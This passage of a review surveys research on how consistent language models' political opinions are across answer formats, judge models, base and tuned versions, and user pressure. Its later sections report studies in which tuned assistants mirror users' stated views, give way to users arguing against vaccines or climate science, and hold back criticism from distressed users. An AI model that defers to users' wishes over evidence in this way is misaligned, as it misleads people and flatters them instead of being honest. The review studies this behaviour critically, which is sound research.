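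The effect of forcing a choice depended on the wording of the instruction. The researchers tried four versions, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. Mistral 7B v0.1 complied with all four. GPT-4 complied with almost none, and the Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned dire consequences. These results only show whether a model picked a side, but they mean that a study that drops invalid answers will cover different propositions for different models, depending on how it forces a choice.

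For the remaining tests, the researchers kept the two models that complied best, Mistral 7B v0.1 and GPT-3.5. They reworded the multiple-choice instruction in ten ways, for example by asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". They then removed the options and used ten prompts that asked for a blog post, a podcast statement or other text on each proposition. These prompts still told the model to take a clear stance.

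| Propositions, out of 62 | Mistral 7B v0.1 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: agrees in one version, disagrees in another | 14 | 23 |
| Open-ended: agrees in one version, disagrees in another | 10 | 13 |
| Mostly agrees in multiple choice, mostly disagrees in writing | 23 | 19 |
| Mostly disagrees in multiple choice, mostly agrees in writing | 0 | 0 |

On about a third of the propositions, each model took one side in multiple choice and the other in writing. The models' answers were more stable across the open-ended prompts than across the multiple-choice ones, even though the open-ended prompts differed more from one another. The researchers warn that this could be because the models tended to disagree with everything in writing. In a sample of 200 written responses that they labelled by hand, 79% disagreed with the proposition.

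A general tendency to disagree would also explain why every reversal went in the same direction. The paper describes the written answers as more right-leaning and more libertarian. But if a model simply disagrees more often when it writes, its apparent shift will depend on the wording of the test's propositions. For instance, disagreeing that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" counts as libertarian, whatever made the model disagree. Adding a reversed version of each proposition would show how much of the shift was political.

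### Asking for arguments instead of a stance

Moore and colleagues also found that written answers were generally somewhat less consistent than multiple-choice ones. On related questions about the same topic, Yi was 27% more consistent in multiple choice than in writing, and StabilityAI's Japanese model was 57% more consistent. Only Llama 2 was less consistent in multiple choice, by about 20%. They compared only tuned models, so their results can't show whether base models' advantage in multiple choice extends to written answers.

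The prompts may explain why this result differs from the one for the Political Compass Test. Moore and colleagues asked each model to "give me arguments about the following question", then had Llama 3 decide which answer the passage favoured. Tuned models often respond with arguments on both sides. In the main comparison, Llama 3 could choose only support or opposition, so small differences in emphasis could decide how it classified a balanced passage. The Political Compass prompts required a stance, which makes this kind of noise less likely.

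Language is another possible cause. The researchers tested Llama 2 in English, Yi in Chinese and StabilityAI's model in Japanese. StabilityAI built its model from Llama 2, yet the two gave opposite results. The extra training, the language or the questions could explain the difference, because all three differed between the two tests.

Some surveys ask open questions that don't call for taking a side, such as what the country's most important problem is. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* found that paraphrasing such questions usually made the answers more varied. It ignored differences in capitals, punctuation and articles, but presumably counted "healthcare" and "the cost of healthcare" as separate answers. Some of the extra variety may therefore reflect different wording rather than different opinions.

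### Closed, scaled and open questions

In a more recent study, *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) kept the subject of each question the same and varied only how models could answer. They put 158 OpinionQA questions related to gender to three tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. In the closed version, the models chose from the original options, listed in up to six orders. In the scaled version, the researchers turned each option into a statement and asked the models how far they agreed with it. In the open version, the models wrote answers without seeing any options, and another model, Qwen2.5 32B, matched each answer to one of the original options. The models answered every version ten times.

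The researchers then measured how far the answers were from those of Americans in Pew's surveys. The table shows a combined distance, where 0 means the model's answers have the same distribution as people's and 1 is the maximum.

| Distance from human answers | Closed | Scaled | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

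All three models' answers were furthest from people's when the models answered in their own words. (The paper's text places open answers between the other two formats, but its results table contradicts this.) The ranking of the models also changed with the question format. Mistral was the closest to people on closed questions and the furthest on scaled ones, while Gemma was the reverse.

The good results for scaled questions come partly from the calculation, as Merzlyakova and colleagues acknowledge. One question asks whether men or women in high office are more honest, or whether there is no difference. Suppose a model fully agrees that there is no difference and mildly disagrees with the other two statements. On a four-point scale from 0 to 1, its ratings are 1, 0.33 and 0.33, which the method rescales to 60%, 20% and 20%. Given the closed question, the same model might choose "no difference"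 every time. Scaling can therefore produce a closer match to a divided public even when the model clearly favors one answer.

Distance from human opinion doesn't measure consistency. A model could be equally far from people in two answer formats yet give completely different answers in each, or give the same unrepresentative answer every time. The results do show that even a comparison between models can depend on the answer format.

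The same study included questions about gender stereotypes, some of which didn't contain enough information to answer. Mistral classed these questions as unanswerable 63.5% of the time when given answer options and 97.5% of the time without them. Llama's rate also rose, from 50.1% to 80.8%, but Gemma's fell from 79.0% to 66.3%, so removing the options doesn't make every tuned model more cautious.

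### Judging the stance of a text

When another model sorts the written answers, its mistakes look like instability in the model under test. If a judge picks the correct stance out of two with probability a, and its errors are independent, it will give the same label to two texts with the same stance with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

At 90% accuracy, a perfectly consistent model would appear to agree with itself only 82% of the time. At 99%, the figure is 98%.

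Some judges are much more accurate than others. The GPT-4 judge in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow* matched human labels on 99% of Mistral's responses and all of GPT-3.5's, probably because the prompts had required a clear stance. In *My Answer is C*, simple text matching identified the chosen option only 55% of the time, and an off-the-shelf Mistral model only 35%. Fine-tuning that model on about 1,000 labelled responses raised its accuracy to 99%. Moore and colleagues had no human labels for their written answers, but found substantial agreement between Llama 3, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, though models that agree can still share the same errors.

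Osman and colleagues provide figures for texts that are harder to judge. They had the tuned Gemma 3 12B respond to politicians' posts in three ways: by choosing a label, by replying to the post, and by sharing it with a comment. From 2,000 posts, they kept the 1,460 on which at least four of the five multiple-choice prompts gave the same label. That label matched the stance of the reply on 59.8% of these posts and the stance of the comment on 55.4%. The two written formats apparently matched on 75.8%. (The paper attributes this last figure to multiple choice and comments, a pair for which it has just given 55.4%.)

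Human annotators checked the judge's labels on text from several models and found it was right about 31 of 35 replies (89%) and 28 of 35 comments (80%). At those rates, it would give matching labels to a reply and a comment with the same stance about 71% to 73% of the time. The two written formats agree about that often, so the judge's errors could account for their disagreements. Those errors can't explain the much lower agreement with multiple choice, where only one of the two labels comes from the judge. The samples are small, but they suggest that this model's stance changed more between choosing and writing than between two kinds of writing.

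Two annotators examined 30 of the disagreements and found only three wrong labels from the judge. Of the 90 responses they read, 22 took a weak or qualified stance, ten missed the post's main point, nine cited a lack of information, and five were refusals, all to multiple-choice prompts. So the disagreements often came from hedging or misreading, and the model seldom gave two firm, opposite answers.

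A model that always writes balanced essays is perfectly consistent if the judge has a neutral category, but may appear to change sides if the judge has none. Excluding refusals also affects the result. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) resubmitted some prompts up to five more times if the model refused or gave no usable rating, excluding only the cases where every attempt failed. This provides more answers to analyse, but it hides the inconsistency of a model that first refuses and later gives an opinion.

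A judge may also have political leanings. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) uses three judges from China, the EU and the United States, none made by the developer of a model being tested. *Framing the Narrative* also uses three judges, takes the median of their scores and hides which model wrote the text. Using several judges reduces the influence of any one judge, but not of a bias they all share.

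Some researchers avoid judging stances. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measured how similar 42 models' responses were in meaning. The average similarity was 0.821 for responses to the same prompt and 0.781 for responses to paraphrases, so rewording made little difference. But two essays on immigration can be very similar in content and reach opposite conclusions. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) calls annotating open-ended answers "highly prone to errors" and instead uses the probability that a model generates a given response. A similar method might suit base models, since a researcher could write a supportive reply and an opposing one and compare how likely the model is to generate each.

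Base models are especially hard to judge because many of their responses don't answer the question. As in multiple choice, dropping those responses makes the model look more stable than it is, while classifying them anyway makes it look unstable.

### Base and tuned models in free text

*Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a direct test. It covers 11 models, including four matched pairs (Falcon 7B, Llama 2 7B and 13B, and Mistral 7B). The models responded to 89 political statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey. Each statement appeared in its original form, reworded, and rewritten to express the opposite political view.

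The researchers combined each form with ten openings, including "Please give your opinion on the provided statement", a request to judge whether the statement was true, and a blank opening. Nine allowed a free-text answer, and the tenth asked for a rating from 1 to 5. Each of the 11 models responded three times to all 30 versions of each statement, producing 88,110 responses in total.

A classifier sorted the responses into agreement, disagreement, neutral and unrelated. The first one they tried performed poorly, so they fine-tuned it on 1,320 responses that one of them had labelled by hand. They then kept only the labels it gave with at least 90% confidence, which meant losing about a third of the data. For left-wing and right-wing statements separately, they calculated

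balance = share of answers that agree − share that disagree

and combined the two into a single score:

political score = (balance on right-wing statements − balance on left-wing statements) / 2

The score runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Base models scored close to zero overall, and tuned models scored further to the left in all three model families. Except for GPT-3.5, the tuned models' scores also shifted less when the opening of the prompt changed. The base version of Llama 2 7B looked moderately left-wing when asked for its opinion but strongly right-wing when the prompt said "Please respond to the provided statement". Its tuned version still scored on the left with that second prompt.

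This is evidence that tuning stabilises a model's overall political position in free text, but its answers to individual statements could still change in ways that cancel out in the score.

The base models' scores are also hard to interpret. A model that agreed with every statement would score zero, because its balance would be 1 on both sides, and a model that answered at random would also score zero on average. Faulborn and colleagues report large uncertainty for the base models because these models gave poorer answers, many of them unusable. If a model agreed or disagreed at random, independently each time, its score would have a standard error of about 0.035 with the full 801 responses per opening, but about 0.10 with only 100 usable ones. Some of the base models' movement between openings could therefore be noise.

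*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar contrast in how well a model's answers on different issues fit together. It took each model's most common answer to 46 American survey items over ten runs, and scored conservative answers as 1 and liberal ones as −1. The variance of these scores is 4s(1 − s), where s is the share of conservative answers, so it is 1 for an even mix and 0.36 when one answer in ten is conservative. Base models were near the maximum, at or above the level of the median voter, while every tuned version was about as uniform as a strong partisan. However, a uniform ideology isn't the same as stable opinions, and a base model that chose at random would also score close to 1.

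Other experiments each lack part of a direct test. Osman and colleagues collected free replies but compared base and tuned models using only multiple-choice labels, so that the judge's errors wouldn't affect the result. Dierking and colleagues showed that training on multiple-choice questions can shift a model's written stance. Bhatia and colleagues tracked written stances throughout training but averaged them over whole topics. A direct test would ask matched base and tuned models the same open questions in several wordings and count how often each model's stance changed on each question. It would also report separately how often each model took no side or gave an unusable answer.

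## Disagreement, pressure and further reflection

Tuned models often change their answers when a user objects, offers an argument or makes clear which answer they want. Preference training can make this more likely by rewarding agreement. On factual questions, though, some evidence suggests that tuning makes models' beliefs slightly more robust.

### Arguments and wishes

Whether a model is wrong to change its answer depends on why it changed. Suppose a model supports a wealth tax. If it becomes less supportive after a user presents evidence that such taxes raise little money, it has responded to an argument. If it changes its answer after the user says only that they dislike the tax, it has deferred to the user's wishes, which is called sycophancy. Users often argue and reveal their wishes in the same message, so the model's final answer may not show which caused the change. Stability isn't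 always good, since a model that ignored good evidence would also look stable.

### How preference training can reward agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) consider raters who compare two responses to a user with a false belief, one that agrees with the user and one that corrects the mistake. Raters may favour the agreeing response because it feels supportive or because they share the mistake. The reward model then learns to score agreement higher, and training makes agreement more common.

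In the simplest case, all responses that agree with the user get one reward and all responses that correct the user get another, so the earlier formula for preference training applies directly. If raters prefer agreement by 55 to 45 and the penalty weight β is 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of 7.4. This changes the behavior of an undecided model more than that of a model that rarely agreed. A model that agreed half the time would then agree 88% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time would rise to only 7%.

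The paper is about false beliefs, but the mechanism should also apply to opinions. Shapira and colleagues point out that raters can favour agreement with users on both sides of an issue. For example, after the training above, a model that had been evenly split on the wealth tax would support it 88% of the time when talking to a supporter and 12% of the time with an opponent. Each user would get a steadier answer than before, but the model's opinion would now depend on who was asking. Base models may be especially susceptible to this, since they are often close to evenly split on opinion questions.

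Even if raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, training on their choices may not make a model agree more often. The reward model learns from the log-odds of those choices, which give strong preferences more weight. Suppose raters favour the agreeing response by 60 to 40 in nine comparisons out of ten, and the correcting response by 99 to 1 in the tenth. The average log-odds in favour of agreement are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so light training would make agreement slightly rarer. The effect of heavy training is harder to predict, because a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can outweigh all the others.

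The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong suggestion, or a challenge to the model's first answer, to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The responses that endorsed the error earned the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

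They then had a tuned model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made the chosen response more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its SFT version. Preference training can therefore strengthen or weaken a model's resistance to a user's mistake, depending on the prompt. Models may be more likely to give in on opinion questions, because raters have no correct answer to reward.

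As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of responses that agree with a false belief, just large enough to keep agreement at its starting level. In the 55 to 45 example, the penalty would be about 0.2, the difference between the two rewards. They haven't tested this in training, and it requires a reliable detector of agreement, including soft or implied agreement. It would be even harder to apply to opinions, since agreeing with a user's opinion isn't necessarily a mistake.

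### Graded belief stability

A model can also be more or less sensitive to other information, whatever the user wants. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* builds on an idea from philosophy, that a stable belief should remain probable when combined with anything else the believer doesn't reject. For a statement P that a model believes, the paper defines

γ(P) = number of other statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t / number of other statements x

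Here x ranges over every other tested statement that the model doesn't disbelieve, Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the lowest probability that counts as belief.

Suppose t is 0.40 and there are four such statements. The probability of "Oslo is in Norway" is 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 after the first three, and 0.20 after the fourth, "Oslo is in Sweden". Three of the four probabilities exceed 0.40, so γ is 0.75. "Paris is in France" might be equally probable on its own but stay above 0.40 after every statement, which would give it a γ of 1.

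The researchers estimated these probabilities with probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal states. They trained the first probe on statements labelled true, false or neither. The "neither" statements described invented things, such as the city of "Norminsk". They counted a new statement as one of the model's beliefs if the probe gave "true" the highest probability of the three labels. They set t to the lowest probability of "true" among these beliefs, which could be as low as a third. They estimated the conditional probabilities with a second probe, trained on statements of the form "Given x, P".

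They applied this method to 12 tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. The typical model had an average γ of 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. A belief's probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability, so γ provides information that confidence alone does not.

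But many of the conditions are unrelated to the belief. Surat's location is irrelevant to Oslo's, so a fall in probability after reading about Surat is more likely to be distraction than reasoning. The scores also depend on how the conditional probabilities are estimated. A second method ranked beliefs similarly but put most scores close to 1.

### Does stability predict behaviour?

To test whether γ predicts behaviour, the researchers paired beliefs that had nearly the same probability but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true or false, then challenged its answer three times, for instance by asking it to double-check. These challenges contained no evidence, so a well-informed model had no reason to change its mind. If u₀ is the probability of the model's first answer and u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the probabilities of that same answer after each challenge, then

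movement = (|u₁ − u₀| + |u₂ − u₁| + |u₃ − u₂|) / 3

Probabilities of 0.95, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.70 give a movement of about 0.12. The measure counts shifts in both directions and doesn't show whether the answer flipped.

The less stable beliefs moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, with medians of 0.01 to 0.03 for the three subjects. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations, included zero in 24 and was entirely below zero in one. The direction is fairly consistent, but γ only weakly predicts how any particular model will behave.

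An appendix compares the tuned models with their base versions on statements that both believed. The tuned version had the higher average stability in 28 of 36 comparisons (77.8%), which the researchers describe as a positive tendency but not a uniform effect. On statements about cities, for example, the base version of Llama 3.2 3B was substantially more stable than the tuned one.

Each model has its own threshold t, which could explain part of the difference. A conditional probability of 0.42 counts as stable if t is 0.40 but not if t is 0.45, so tuning could raise γ just by lowering t. The experiment compared pairs of beliefs within each model, so it also doesn't show that tuned models resist users better than base models. The link between γ and movement was weaker in base models, possibly because they had to read the conversation as a plain transcript.

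All of these statements are factual. The probes were trained on statements with known labels, which opinions don't have. Even if tuning makes a model's knowledge of cities more robust, its opinions could still change easily.

### Five turns of argument

Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, tested the opinions of 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese conversations. The 38 topics ranged from abortion and pension reform to vaccines and free will. Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who supported a claim, opposed it or was undecided, and talked to each assistant for five turns. The user repeatedly asked for the assistant's opinion in direct conversations, and debated the topic without asking for it in the others.

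A judge model classified the assistant's last reply as agreement, disagreement, neutrality or refusal. An assistant counted as holding a position if it took the same side in conversations with at least two of the three users and never took the opposite side. It counted as mirroring the user if it agreed with the supporter and disagreed with the opponent.

| Share of topics, direct questions → sustained argument | Held a position | Mirrored the user |
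|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.3% → 55.3% | 23.7% → 36.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0% → 60.5% | 5.3% → 7.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 55.3% → 60.5% | 31.6% → 23.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.5% → 21.1% | 55.3% → 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.6% → 10.5% | 21.1% → 86.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.1% → 2.6% | 34.2% → 94.7% |
| Median of all 13 | 39.5% → 18.4% | 50.0% → 78.9% |

The paper describes the increase in mirroring as two- to threefold, but the medians differ by a factor of only 1.6. Most assistants still usually mirrored the user after sustained argument. Some even gave way to users who argued against vaccines, evolution or human-caused climate change, and good arguments can hardly explain that. Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 show that tuned models don't have to behave this way.

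When Nogueira and colleagues repeated 148 conversations with identical settings, the verdict stayed the same in 117 (79.1%). A verdict on one topic is therefore not very reliable, but chance can't explain so much mirroring. An assistant that took sides at random would contradict both users as often as it mirrored them, yet no assistant except Haiku contradicted both users or stayed neutral throughout on more than 5.3% of topics.

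The comparison between the two kinds of conversation is less reliable because the judge's instructions differed. In debates, the judge assessed whether the assistant conceded, resisted or stayed balanced. It might have counted an assistant as agreeing if the assistant accepted several of the user's points but not the conclusion. Each user also mainly argued one side, so an assistant could mirror both users by responding to the arguments it was given.

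A further experiment helps to separate the effect of arguments from the effect of the user's wishes. Opus 4.6 and two weaker models argued with assistants that had stayed neutral when the user was undecided. Opus won them over in 83.6% of conversations and the weakest model, Sabiazinho-4, in 77.3%. When an assistant had already taken a side, Opus moved it to the opposite side in 71.0% of conversations and Sabiazinho-4 did so in 58.6%. Better arguments therefore seem to matter, mostly when the assistant has a position to defend. But the much weaker Sabiazinho-4 still reversed most positions, which suggests that much of the effect came from persistence or the user's evident wishes.

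The assistants' answers also changed within a conversation. The judge assessed 289 conversations turn by turn and gave the same verdict throughout in only 31.5% of them. The most common change was from neutral to agreement. The share of replies that matched a partisan user's side rose from 22% on the first turn to 71% on the last in direct conversations, and from 41% to 78% in debates. A survey that records only the first reply would miss much of this change.

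The benchmark included no base models, so it can't show whether tuning caused the mirroring. Nogueira and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Hong and colleagues (2025), who found that alignment tuning increased sycophancy in multi-turn conversations and that larger models were less sycophantic.

### One opposing sentence

Even a very short argument can change some of a model's answers. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine tuned models about 24 political issues, most of them international, such as the Kashmir dispute and the blockade of Qatar. They worded each question in three ways and took the majority answer as the model's stance. They then changed the question by adding a brief argument against that stance, adding arguments for both sides, reversing the framing, or translating it into a language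 of the countries concerned.

The stance stayed the same under every change tested in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. An opposing argument changed it in 45 cases, and arguments for both sides changed it in 37. Most of that gap comes from Mistral 7B; for the other eight models, the figures are 31 and 29. If the models had mainly been responding to arguments, or to a hint of what the user wanted, the one-sided version should have changed far more answers than the balanced one. Many of the changes may have come from altering the prompt at all, or from random sampling, since the temperature was fairly high.

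GPT-5's answers about the Arab Spring show that a reversal can be smaller than it looks. When asked directly, it answered that a desire for democracy was the main cause, alongside unemployment and corruption. After a brief counterargument, it named corruption and unemployment as the main causes and described democracy as a means of addressing them. The accounts are similar, but they led to opposite answers to a yes/no question.

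Translation changed the stance in 30 of 126 cases. On the Aegean islands, GPT-4o mini favoured Greece when the question was in Greek and Turkey when it was in Turkish. Alali and colleagues suspect that text in each language tends to favour the side that speaks it. The language of the question is also a clue to the user's likely sympathies, so sycophancy could produce the same result. The count of 30 is somewhat inflated because, when the countries in a dispute had different languages, a change in either translation was enough to count.

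### When the user is lonely or distressed

A user's mood is irrelevant to whether they behaved badly, so it shouldn't change a model's judgment. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested seven tuned models on 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts and 400 that expressed unpopular opinions. Each model first evaluated a post as someone else's, then replied to it as if the user had written it.

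Models often judged a person's behaviour wrong in the first case but not in the second. They left out between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of their critical judgments when replying to the user. Changes in the other direction were much rarer. However, the prompts differed in more than authorship. Only the first included a request for an evaluation, which may be why some replies to the second left out criticism.

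The effect of emotion is clearer, since the post and the request stayed the same. Li and colleagues added a note about the user's recent mood to the model's instructions. Loneliness raised the share of withheld criticism by an average of 12.9 percentage points and distress by 10.3. Even joy raised it by 7.8, so part of the effect may come from mentioning any emotion. Claude changed little in response to the note but considerably more when the user described the distress in an earlier message.

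On the unpopular opinions, the models usually avoided the issue instead of switching sides. When the note described the user as angry, the share of GPT-4o's disagreements that turned into no stance rose by 63 percentage points, although it had originally disagreed with only about 38 posts. A tactful person might also postpone criticism, but the user would see no sign that the model had judged the same post differently when it seemed to be someone else's.

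### Does thinking longer help?

Step-by-step reasoning makes models less sensitive to the position of a correct answer, so it might steady their opinions too. Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Think Again!* with ten tuned models and 20 topics, each with 12 to 38 questions. The models answered directly, after writing out their reasoning, or after reviewing that reasoning and reconsidering. They answered each question five times with their usual sampling settings.

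The researchers scored answers from −1 to 1, with strong views at either end and neutral at 0. They measured how well a model repeated itself and how well its answers to different questions on a topic fit together:

reliability = 1 − average difference between pairs of repeated answers / 2

consistency = 1 − standard deviation of the model's average answers to the topic's questions

If a model answers "agree" four times and "neutral" once, its reliability is 0.9. The strength of a model's opinions is measured as the average distance of its answers from neutral.

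| Direct / reasoning / reflection | Reliability | Consistency | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.99 / 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.36 / 0.45 / 0.47 | 0.79 / 0.69 / 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 / 0.89 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.43 / 0.44 / 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.95 / 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.58 / 0.57 / 0.61 | 0.36 / 0.54 / 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 / 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.54 / 0.49 / 0.50 | 0.45 / 0.64 / 0.62 |
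| DeepSeek 3 | 0.91 / 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.45 / 0.48 / 0.52 | 0.65 / 0.62 / 0.59 |

Reasoning lowered reliability in nine of the ten models, and none was more reliable with reflection than when answering directly. Kour and colleagues suggest that each run can follow a different line of reasoning to a different answer.

Reflection raised consistency in nine models, by up to 0.11. The largest gains came in models whose opinions also became weaker, and weaker opinions alone can raise the score. A model that alternates between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" has a consistency of 0, one that alternates between "agree" and "disagree" has 0.5, and one that is always neutral has 1. But Qwen2.5 72B became slightly more consistent while its opinions grew stronger, so weaker opinions can't explain every gain.

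When answering directly, Llama 3.3 70B almost always repeated its earlier answers, yet it had the lowest consistency within topics. The tuned Llama 3 70B in Moore and colleagues' study showed a similar pattern. Kour and colleagues accept that apparent inconsistency may reflect a nuanced view. Llama 3.3 70B also wrote the questions, and no outside experts checked them for balance.

Kour and colleagues conclude that newer versions of a model are less consistent and hold stronger opinions than older ones. This is clear for DeepSeek and IBM's Granite. On direct questions, DeepSeek's consistency fell from 0.57 to 0.45 and Granite's from 0.56 to 0.42. But GPT-4o was slightly more consistent than the older GPT-4 Turbo when it answered directly, and the two Llama models differ greatly in size as well as version. In all these tests, models reasoned only when the prompt instructed them to, so the results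 may not hold for newer models trained to reason at length.
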